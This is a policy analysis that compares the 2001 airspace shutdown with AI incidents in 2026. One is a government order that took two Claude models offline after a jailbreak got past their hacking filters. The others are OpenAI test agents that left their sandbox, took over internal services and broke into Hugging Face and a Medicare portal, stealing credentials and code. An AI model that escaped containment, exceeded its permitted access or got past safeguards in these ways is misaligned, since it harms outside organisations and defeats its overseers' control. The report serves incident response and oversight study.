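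The government had a 1971 plan for clearing the airspace in a defence emergency, and the FAA had grounded civilian aircraft for military exercises at least three times. According to AIN, the officials on duty probably didn't know the plan existed. They improvised much the same steps, and the FAA had to retrieve the plan from its archives afterwards.

Controllers could carry out the order to land aircraft because the work was familiar. The aircraft in the FAA's count were flying on filed plans under controllers' direction, so the controllers knew where they were and could speak to them. Airlines could also contact their own crews. Time's *The Day the FAA Stopped the World* describes controllers telling pilots to contact their companies, which passed on the news and the instruction to land. Levin reports that controllers diverted about 20 planes an hour on a normal day, but more than 1,100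 in the first 15 minutes after the order. That was about 220 times the usual rate, but thousands of controllers shared the work, and each dealt only with the planes on one screen.

Landing also put planes in a known safe state, a condition in which a system can do little further harm and which its operators already know how to reach. A plane on the ground with its passengers off is no use as a missile, and every crew can land. Sliney did not need to know how many more hijackers there were before deciding, because being wrong about the danger would have resulted in stranded passengers and large bills. Since planes cannot stop in mid-air, controllers had to bring down those already flying, while the ground stop, which took effect almost at once, kept the number aloft from growing.

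At the hearing, one commissioner suggested that the two decisions had not really been Sliney's to make. Sliney replied that he was responsible for running the airspace safely and believed he had the authority. He called the national ground stop a larger version of a familiar remedy, and Belger agreed that the command centre ordered smaller ones daily, so nobody had to establish a new legal power.

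The FAA was lucky too. The weather was excellent across the country, and most of the first flights from the West Coast had not yet left. By late afternoon there could have been 7,500 aircraft in the air.

The order only worked on pilots willing to obey it. United 93 was still flying when Sliney gave it, and its hijackers ignored controllers. Clearing the sky could make such a plane easier to find, but stopping it required force.

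### The fighters that arrived too late

FAA procedure for a hijacking assumed that the pilot would report it, that officials would have time to consult, and that the hijacker wanted to land and negotiate. A controller was to tell a supervisor, who would inform FAA headquarters. Headquarters would ask the Pentagon's command centre for an escort, which would need approval from the defence secretary's office before orders went down through NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The fighter was then supposed to follow five miles behind the airliner and watch it.

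| Flight | FAA staff suspect or recognise hijacking | Air defenders hear of a problem | Crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:37 | 8:46 |
| United 175 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03 |
| American 77 | About 9:20 | 9:34, as missing | 9:37 |
| United 93 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03 |

These times are from the 9/11 Commission. The National Security Archive's *FAA Believed Second 9/11 Plane Heading Towards NY for Emergency Landing* (2005) describes an FAA chronology in which the military was notified about United 175 at 8:43, but this is hard to believe because controllers had seen nothing wrong with the flight by then.

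The best warning came when the Boston centre skipped the procedure and telephoned NORAD's north-eastern sector directly. It had already tried an Atlantic City fighter base that no longer kept jets on alert. A general told the sector's commander to launch fighters and get permission later. The fighters took off with no target at 8:53, seven minutes after American 11 had crashed.

The chain of command failed where staff followed it. A New York manager who tried to report the second hijacking was told that regional managers were discussing a hijacked plane and refused to be disturbed. The Cleveland centre offered to call a nearby military base about United 93, but Herndon replied that people much higher up had to decide. Thirteen minutes later, Herndon raised the matter with headquarters and was told that "everybody just left the room". Headquarters never asked the military for help with United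 93.

Bad information wasted some of the remaining time. At 9:21 the FAA told air defenders that American 11 was still flying and heading for Washington, though it had crashed 35 minutes earlier. Fighters from Langley, Virginia, took off to meet it. A standard flight plan then sent them east over the ocean, and they were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon.

The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each ran a separate conference call, and before 10:00 none of them included the right people from both the FAA and the military. Belger had assumed the Pentagon's command centre was listening to the FAA's call, as it always had in his 30 years at the FAA. An officer at the centre said staff had monitored the call only occasionally. An FAA representative finally joined the Pentagon's call at 10:17, but had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the people making decisions.

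Between 10:10 and 10:15, Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighters to engage a hijacked plane, United 93, which had already crashed. The authorisation reached the north-eastern sector in a chat message at 10:31, but officers there were unsure what it meant and did not pass it to the pilots, whose orders were still to identify aircraft. At 10:39 Cheney wrongly told the defence secretary that the pilots had the order and had already shot down a couple of planes. Meanwhile, other fighters were taking off from Andrews Air Force Base with permission to fire at their own discretion. Their commander had arranged this permission through the Secret Service without NORAD's knowledge.

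General Larry Arnold, who commanded air defence over the continental United States, defended the officers at the hearing. He said that crews train to receive permission to fire only when they need it, and that commanders were worried about shooting down an innocent plane. They had reason to worry, since at about 10:30 Cheney repeated the authorisation against an aircraft reportedly a few miles away, which turned out to be a medical helicopter.

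The landing order is an imperfect comparison for a shoot-down order, because officials can reverse a landing order but not a missile. They should therefore demand more certainty before anyone fires, even when the chain of command is well practised. But passing on the news required no decision to use force, so this doesn't excuse the missing telephone numbers or the 33 minutes between FAA headquarters learning about United 93 and the military hearing of it. The FAA set up direct lines to NORAD soon after the attacks. Yet Sliney told the commission in 2004 that when an unidentified plane had approached New York a few weeks earlier, he had needed several minutes to find out whether he could request fighters, and the plane had passed Manhattan by then.

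### Reopening the sky

Reopening the sky to commercial flights took nearly 47 hours from the time it was clear, about 18 times as long as clearing it. According to the FAA's *Airports to Remain Closed, Mineta Says* (2001) and later announcements, on 12 September the government allowed airlines only to continue diverted flights and move empty planes. Commercial flights could resume from 11:00 on 13 September, one airport at a time, after staff had emptied and searched the terminals. The closure had covered 460 airports with control towers and more than 15,000 without, according to AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001). Many private planes could fly from 14 September, though not near New York or Washington.

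Deciding how to make flying safe again took longer than landing the planes. Landing them had removed the immediate danger but had not fixed the weaknesses the hijackers had exploited, so officials had to write new security rules and airports had to adopt them. Many FAA employees worked 14 to 16 hours a day for the next 45 days. On 22 September a new law gave airlines up to $5 billion in compensation for losses from the closure and the attacks, and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees.

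Canada took in flights that the United States turned away. About 400 aircraft were crossing the Atlantic towards the United States, and more than 240 were too far along to turn back, according to Kaduck's *Nav Canada tackles emergency*. Transport Canada's *Four Days in September* gives the final count as 224 diverted flights with more than 33,000 passengers. Gander, a Newfoundland town of 10,347 people, received 38 flights and 6,600 passengers, according to Scanlon's *Helping the other victims of September 11* (2003). The United States could refuse these planes quickly only because Canada had runways for them and was willing to accept passengers whom American officials considered a possible threat.

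### Hosted models and scattered agents

An AI model that runs only on its developer's servers has most of the features that made the closure work. Every request passes through the company, whose engineers already limit traffic and withdraw faulty versions routinely. An outside order has to reach only that company, as it did when the government took two Claude models offline in June 2026. Refusing all requests is usually a safe state for the model, but not necessarily for its customers. A hospital that relies on the model needs another way to do the same work, just as the transatlantic flights needed somewhere else to land, such as Gander.

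People trying to stop an AI agent working inside many organisations would have few of these advantages. Its developer may be able to stop the model behind it, but nobody can see in one place every program it has started or every account it has opened. The organisations it has entered may share no emergency channel, and none has authority over the others' machines. Stopping the agent is also not always safe. If it is halted while moving a database, it may leave the data split between two places, so its operators would need to decide beforehand when it can safely stop.

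If the agent is also evading control, responders are in a position more like the air defenders' than Sliney's. They have to find something that has stopped identifying itself, using reports from organisations that may not know whom to call. By 9:00 that morning, the two airlines and the FAA each had only part of the information, even though they had worked together for decades.

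## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, not to let foreign nationals use the two newest without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone that night, less than five hours after the order arrived. The government took 18 days to lift the restriction. It had never before used export controls to limit access to a particular AI model, so the episode is the best measurement yet of how quickly a state can take a frontier model out of use.

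### From a phone call to a takedown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. The company says it can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that block dangerous requests about hacking. The American and British governments had helped to test those filters, and a source close to the company told Axios that the American government had not objected to the release (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

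Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak (a way around the filters). Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a White House call arranged for another purpose, and officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. A person familiar with the discussions told Politico that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). If the jailbreak came up by chance, the news reached a cabinet member within a day partly because Jassy already had a White House call scheduled.

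Senior officials met on Friday morning. A White House official told Politico that they checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, and felt they had proof. They then called Anthropic.

| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, about 1 pm | Officials tell Anthropic by phone to remove both models within 90 minutes |
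| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users have lost access |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

According to people close to Anthropic, the 90-minute deadline was set in the phone call, not the letter. By their account it ran out at about 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter arrived, and the letter took effect immediately. A senior White House official told Politico that officials spent hours begging the company to cooperate. Both accounts could be true, since a demand at 1 pm could easily have led to four hours of argument. Politico reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls, defended the safeguards and asked for more time and information, but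 did not promise to withdraw the model.

The two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic had a real chance to fix the problem first. Anthropic's sources say the initial call included no details of the threat. But the company had reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak by that evening, and Amazon had apparently already told it about the finding. Anthropic may not have known until Friday that the government considered this a national security matter.

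The models went offline about 4 hours 40 minutes after the letter and about nine hours after the first demand. Much of the time between the demand and the letter was spent trying to persuade Anthropic to act voluntarily. Anthropic has not explained in either of its two public accounts what it did between 5:21 and 10 pm.

### How one letter could do this

Export controls usually apply to items on a published list. A company that wants to send a listed item abroad applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. For the Claude models, the department instead used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement begins as soon as the company is informed. BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according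 to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter to Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before (Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The second is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules made under the act. That section lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as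 China and Russia.

The letter also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, because giving them controlled technology counts as a "deemed export" to their home countries. Permanent residents are exempt, but many of Anthropic's foreign employees were not.

The government did not need to hold a hearing or publish a rule. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally makes agencies propose a rule and invite comments before adopting it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter either. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler said "is informed" letters do not need their approval (S&P Global, 2026). Legal authorisation took no more than an afternoon, compared with the 98 days for which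 a legal obstacle held up the swine flu vaccine in 1976.

Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Under the 2018 act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties can reach $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A company with hundreds of millions of users could commit many violations within hours, so guessing at users' nationalities would have been reckless.

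It is doubtful that the law reached this far. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 do not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the department already had that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user receives only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, a technique called distillation. But the rules on deemed exports exclude the machine-readable version of a program, even though programmers can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from it.

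Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more favorable to the government and found its legal framework plausible on its face. He suggested that instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. But he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and Lutnick had not made that argument. The letter restricted the models as a whole for every foreign national worldwide, although section 744.22 concerns particular countries.

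Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. These legal doubts did not slow the takedown, because Anthropic complied first and objected publicly. They would matter much more if a company went to court on the first night.

### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Lutnick wrote that officials saw a risk of foreign military intelligence services using the models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak gave access to a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of putting its product ahead of safety. A senior official told FOX Business that the company had responded recklessly. The FOX Business article, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, also reports that Amazon and five other companies found a way to access the stronger model's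 full hacking abilities.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes something much smaller, a technique that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company had heard of only one jailbreak being shared with the government, and believed the order was a misunderstanding. It later reported that, in Amazon's tests, Fable 5 had found several vulnerabilities and written code to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded.

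Outside specialists broadly agreed with that result, in which Anthropic had an obvious interest. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. On 14 June, more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. Two days later it had close to 150 signatories, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). According to SC Media, the signatories argued that models of this class were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that the jailbreak only allowed a security review of code.

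On the public evidence, Anthropic and the security experts have the better case about this jailbreak. The government has not published an analysis showing that the jailbreak unlocked abilities other models lacked. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. According to Anthropic, researchers there have tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong.

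Officials had only a day's information on Friday, but they had reasons to act at once. Anthropic had spent two months warning that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release. Once officials heard that someone had got past the filters on such a model, they couldn't know within hours whether the next attempt would get much further. A temporary suspension is also easier to justify on thin evidence than an irreversible measure. The case for waiting is that the suspension took only hours to impose, so officials could have prepared the letter, given the company the weekend to block the technique, and sent the letter if the company failed.

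Past disputes make it harder to judge the government's motives. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to about 50 more organisations than the government had approved. Sacks insisted that the past disputes had nothing to do with the order. If the *Post* report is right, the jailbreak may have settled a weeks-old argument inside the government, which would help explain why the decision took only a day.

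### Eighteen days to reverse

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials the next day, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many specialists say no developer knows how to build such safeguards, so the models would never have returned if that had been the real condition.

Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence but set no standard for lifting the requirement. On 18 June two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked him what would justify lifting it and who would decide (Representative Liccardo's office (2026)). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that another part of section 4817 requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control.

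Mythos 5, the more powerful model, came back first because Anthropic gave it to so few users. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees from the model's licence requirement, while keeping the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees in the letter, but only for Mythos 5. They were still barred from Fable 5, whose safeguards the company was trying to repair. Rozenshtein had foreseen this problem.

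The restrictions ended four days later. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, at the price of interrupting more harmless programming work. That it could do this in under three weeks lends some support to officials who had wanted a repair from the start. Lutnick lifted the controls after the company agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic listed its own commitments:

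- Government testers would get early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards.
- It would quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse to officials.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It would work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for testing.

Most of these concern future models rather than the flaw that prompted the order. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how hard they are to discover. Officials had no such agreed scale on 12 June.

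News reports of the interruption's length range from two to three weeks. The controls lasted 18 days, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on the nineteenth day. Reversing the order took more than 90 times as long as carrying it out. After the September 2001 attacks, reopening American airspace to commercial flights took about 18 times as long as clearing it.

### What it cost

Customers had no warning. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies that had built Fable 5 into their products to find every program that called it, including those that had switched to the newest model automatically. The damage must have been limited because Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, stayed online as a substitute, and Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would be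 far more disruptive, and officials would have to weigh that before issuing such an order.

Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software, which was the signatories' main complaint. Foreign governments and companies learned that Washington could cut them off on a Friday evening. In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators warned that such uncertainty would push customers towards Chinese models (Senator Warner's office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the order, though share prices move for many reasons. Among their nine requests, they asked how a company could present evidence or appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk.

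The order also changed how other developers behaved. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. The review process in Executive Order 14409 is formally voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had tools to use if they stayed out of it. This pressure may lead companies to tell officials about dangerous models sooner, but it could also make them slower to report a jailbreak if they expect the report to get their product taken off the market.

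### Why it worked, and where it would not

The takedown was quick because Anthropic ran the service, employed the people who could switch it off, and obeyed the order. It had resisted the telephone request for hours, but complied the same evening once a signed order with penalties arrived. For a company like this, the power to compel mattered more than the technical work. An unwilling developer could have sought an injunction, or pretended to comply, since officials had no way to check.

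The government also got a complete public shutdown by accident. Lutnick's letter concerned foreign nationals, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not verify nationality quickly. If developers now build nationality checks, as their lawyers have reason to recommend, the same letter would leave the model available to citizens and permanent residents in the United States. It would do little to stop an American criminal, and even less to stop a model that was causing harm without anyone's instruction. Bills in Congress would create a dedicated shutdown power.

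Even on 12 June, the order stopped people from using the models but did not require Anthropic to stop running them. The company's American staff could lawfully have kept both running internally. In a loss of control, the danger might come from models running inside the company, so officials would need to order the company to shut them down and have some way to confirm that it had.

The letter also could not have recalled a copy that had left Anthropic's control. Kimi K2.7, which reproduced the exploit from Amazon's report, is an open-weight model, and anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it throughout the 18 days.

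## Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents in 2026

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into the computers of two outside organisations. One was Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The other was Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to complete tasks OpenAI had set them. Nobody had told them to attack either organisation, and OpenAI did not know they had broken in.

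When the US government took two Claude models offline that June, officials already knew which models worried them and which company to call. Detection and notification took about three days in that case, but accounted for most of the time in the two intrusions by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face detected its intrusion within days but could not tell whose agents were responsible. Services Australia learned of its intrusion from an email 83 days later.

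### Warnings at OpenAI

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Who | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Investigate a monitoring alert and let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI | Finds that agents have taken over an internal service and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI | Resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents | Break into Hugging Face |
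| 16 July | Hugging Face | Discloses the intrusion, having contained it and told law enforcement |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Receives another alert and begins stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | Both companies | Link OpenAI's agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Tells the public that its models were involved |

OpenAI was testing how well the agents could find and exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. By late May an OpenAI team had already noticed agents going online without permission, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on its research network. Staff traced the activity to the test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

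Eight days later, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. The responders took the service offline that day and rebuilt it, and the company resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. By early on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping the evaluation would have caused little disruption, since nobody outside the company depended on it and staff could have run it again later. It is less clear that stopping it on 27 June would have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI might have fixed the flaw it knew about and restarted the tests a few days later, as it did in July.

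The decision to resume on 7 July looks worse, because by then staff had proof that agents had taken over part of the company's own network. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating with one another. They treated the takeover as a fault in one piece of software and fixed that fault.

OpenAI uses an automatic system to review what agents do in its commercial products, but had not applied it to these evaluations. When staff later ran the system on a sample of the agents' activity, they found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Because the sample came from runs already known to be bad, the test did not measure how many false alarms the system would raise on ordinary runs. Still, the result suggests that OpenAI could have avoided some of the delay with a tool it already had.

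The company is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. The on-call staff on 27 June had no such rules and had to judge for themselves whether they were looking at an emergency.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. They were still copying its source code early on Monday, about 44 hours later. They took four private code repositories, passwords and access keys.

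In a statement reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July and said it had detected and responded to it "earlier this week". Detection therefore took five days at most, and the weekend may have accounted for part of that time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists several improvements, including that serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's alerts had a similar timing problem, since 27 June was a Saturday and 5 and 19 July were Sundays.

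Hugging Face handled the containment itself. It revoked and replaced the stolen credentials, tightened the controls on its servers and hired outside forensic specialists. It used AI for much of the detection and analysis, although the safeguards on commercial models at first blocked its responders, according to SecurityBrief UK. Filters that stop a model from helping attackers can also slow down victims trying to understand an attack.

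Hugging Face still did not know which model was behind the intrusion. On 17 July OpenAI contacted it, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Hugging Face knew that agents had attacked it but not whose they were, and OpenAI did not know that the agents were its own. Airlines and air traffic controllers had been in much the same position on 11 September 2001.

OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, just after five on a Sunday morning in California. Responders began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours later, and in the meantime agents extended their access to OpenAI's own systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and called the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which also found an outside account that the agents had used. These details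 were enough to link the two cases. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began.

Stopping the evaluation took hours, but shutting down the models took longer, even though they were on systems OpenAI controlled and its management wanted them off. By 23 July staff had reported that all work using the main model's family had stopped. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model, which it had never intended to release, and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version that staff had since identified.

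OpenAI could have completed the shutdown in less than ten days, but it dealt with the most dangerous activity first and decided on the wider shutdown later. Still, the version found on 29 July shows that even a willing developer may not have a complete list of where its models are running. A government ordering a developer to shut down a model would need to check that list as well as the developer's promise to comply.

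### What governments did about Hugging Face

In the accounts given by Hugging Face and OpenAI, companies did all the containment. Hugging Face removed the agents' access to its systems, and OpenAI stopped the agents. OpenAI's description of its response mentions lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, the AI research groups METR and Redwood Research, and the companies affected, but no government body.

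Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July. Police or intelligence agencies may have worked on the case without announcing it. On 21 July Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, relayed Hugging Face's disclosure in a bulletin, *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). US guidance followed in October. Such warnings help other organisations protect themselves, but these came after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion.

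More legal power would not have made much difference during the intrusion itself. The US government had taken about nine hours from its first call to Anthropic to get the Claude models offline, so in principle it could have stopped OpenAI's agents within the 44 hours they spent in Hugging Face's systems. But it would have had to know about the intrusion while it was happening, and to know that the agents were OpenAI's, which Hugging Face itself did not know until 20 July.

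A government could have helped connect the two companies. An office that knew about OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July might have suspected a link as soon as it read Hugging Face's disclosure. That could have saved up to four days, during which agents were still active at OpenAI and could have attacked someone else.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian breach happened first, although OpenAI found it later. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, an agent working on a question about medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and many news reports have dated the breach to 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

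Much of what followed is public because Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them.

Services Australia appears not to have noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2:42 am on Thursday 10 September, Canberra time, using an address the agency provides for the public to report security problems.

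The email described a "security vulnerability" that one of OpenAI's models had found and used, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The agency's cybersecurity team first noticed it at 2:12 pm on Friday, almost 36 hours after it arrived, during what the agency calls a daily sweep of the inbox. If staff check an inbox at the same time every day, a message should wait no more than about 24 hours, so someone had apparently missed or skipped a check.

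Staff began to assess the report that Friday but did not start testing whether the flaw was real until Monday 14 September. The agency's security operations centre runs around the clock, so people were on duty all weekend. On Monday staff also began repairs, before they had finished checking, and the agency's head of information security gave other technology executives a first warning. Analysts in the operations centre worked on the case overnight. On Tuesday the cybersecurity team confirmed the flaw with help from specialists who test the agency's defences.

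Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national agency for electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, about the breach the same day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on *Guardian* reporting. The Prime Minister's office did not learn of it until nine days after the email, around 19 September. Nor did the National Office of Cyber Security and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, which coordinate the response to cyber incidents, or Australia's AI Safety Institute, whose job is to understand dangerous behaviour by AI.

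Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the company offered them. Albanese announced the breach at the United Nations in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia).

### Dividing the 97 days

| Period | Days | Who had the information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 | OpenAI, in logs it had not reviewed |
| OpenAI's record to its email | At least 29 | OpenAI |
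| Email to first reading | 1.5 | Services Australia |
| First reading to confirmation | About 4 | Services Australia |
| Confirmation to the Prime Minister's office | About 4 | Services Australia and the Signals Directorate |
| Prime Minister's office to public statement | About 5 | Central government |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days, or 86 per cent. Services Australia took at least five of the rest. Another four are harder to assign, because after 15 September either the agency or the Signals Directorate could have called the Prime Minister's office. Central government took the last five. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready to, so they probably spent part of that time preparing the announcement.

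This division slightly understates the government's responsibility. Services Australia was responsible for the security of its own portal, and it took almost three months to notice that an outsider had run commands on it. Both organisations therefore failed to detect the intrusion during the first 54 days.

OpenAI alone was responsible for the next 29 days of delay. The company says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account, though the notice it sent to Australia after a month was five paragraphs long. It accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting has some merit, since an early warning can be wrong and send the recipient looking in the wrong place. But in July, OpenAI told the software company JFrog about a flaw in one of JFrog's products a day after discovering that agents had taken over the service that ran on it, and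 it contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials.

The delay left the portal exposed to anyone else who found the flaw. The agent's visit was over on 19 June, and OpenAI found no sign that it had kept any access. But the vulnerability stayed open, and for at least 33 days after 12 August, OpenAI knew about it while Services Australia had not begun to repair it. A one-sentence warning from OpenAI on 12 August would have been enough for the agency to take the portal offline. That would have inconvenienced people looking for Medicare statistics, but it would not have affected anyone seeking treatment.

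The 7-1-7 target for disease outbreaks allows seven days for detection, one for reporting and seven for the early response. OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach and at least 29 to report it. Services Australia had begun repairs within five days of the email and confirmed the flaw a day later, so its technical response may have met the seven-day target, depending on when staff finished the repairs. The late notice to the Prime Minister's office did not delay the technical staff, because they did not need his permission to repair the portal.

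It may have held up others. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the activity had also involved websites and systems linked to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. Two of those bodies belong to state governments, over which Services Australia has no authority. Checking with all of them was a job for a national coordinator, which did not know about the breach until around 19 September.

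### Limited harm and a long delay

In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or deleted any data. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and written a small test file to the server. The government's description was similar. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. When he announced the breach, Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

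The two accounts are not fully independent, because the agency learned what had happened from OpenAI and had to look for traces of it almost three months later. But neither has reported any harm to patients, and a portal that publishes statistics is unlikely to hold patient records.

Hugging Face lost more, because the agents took working credentials and private source code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models. But Hugging Face's initial investigation found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models, its users' datasets or the software it distributes.

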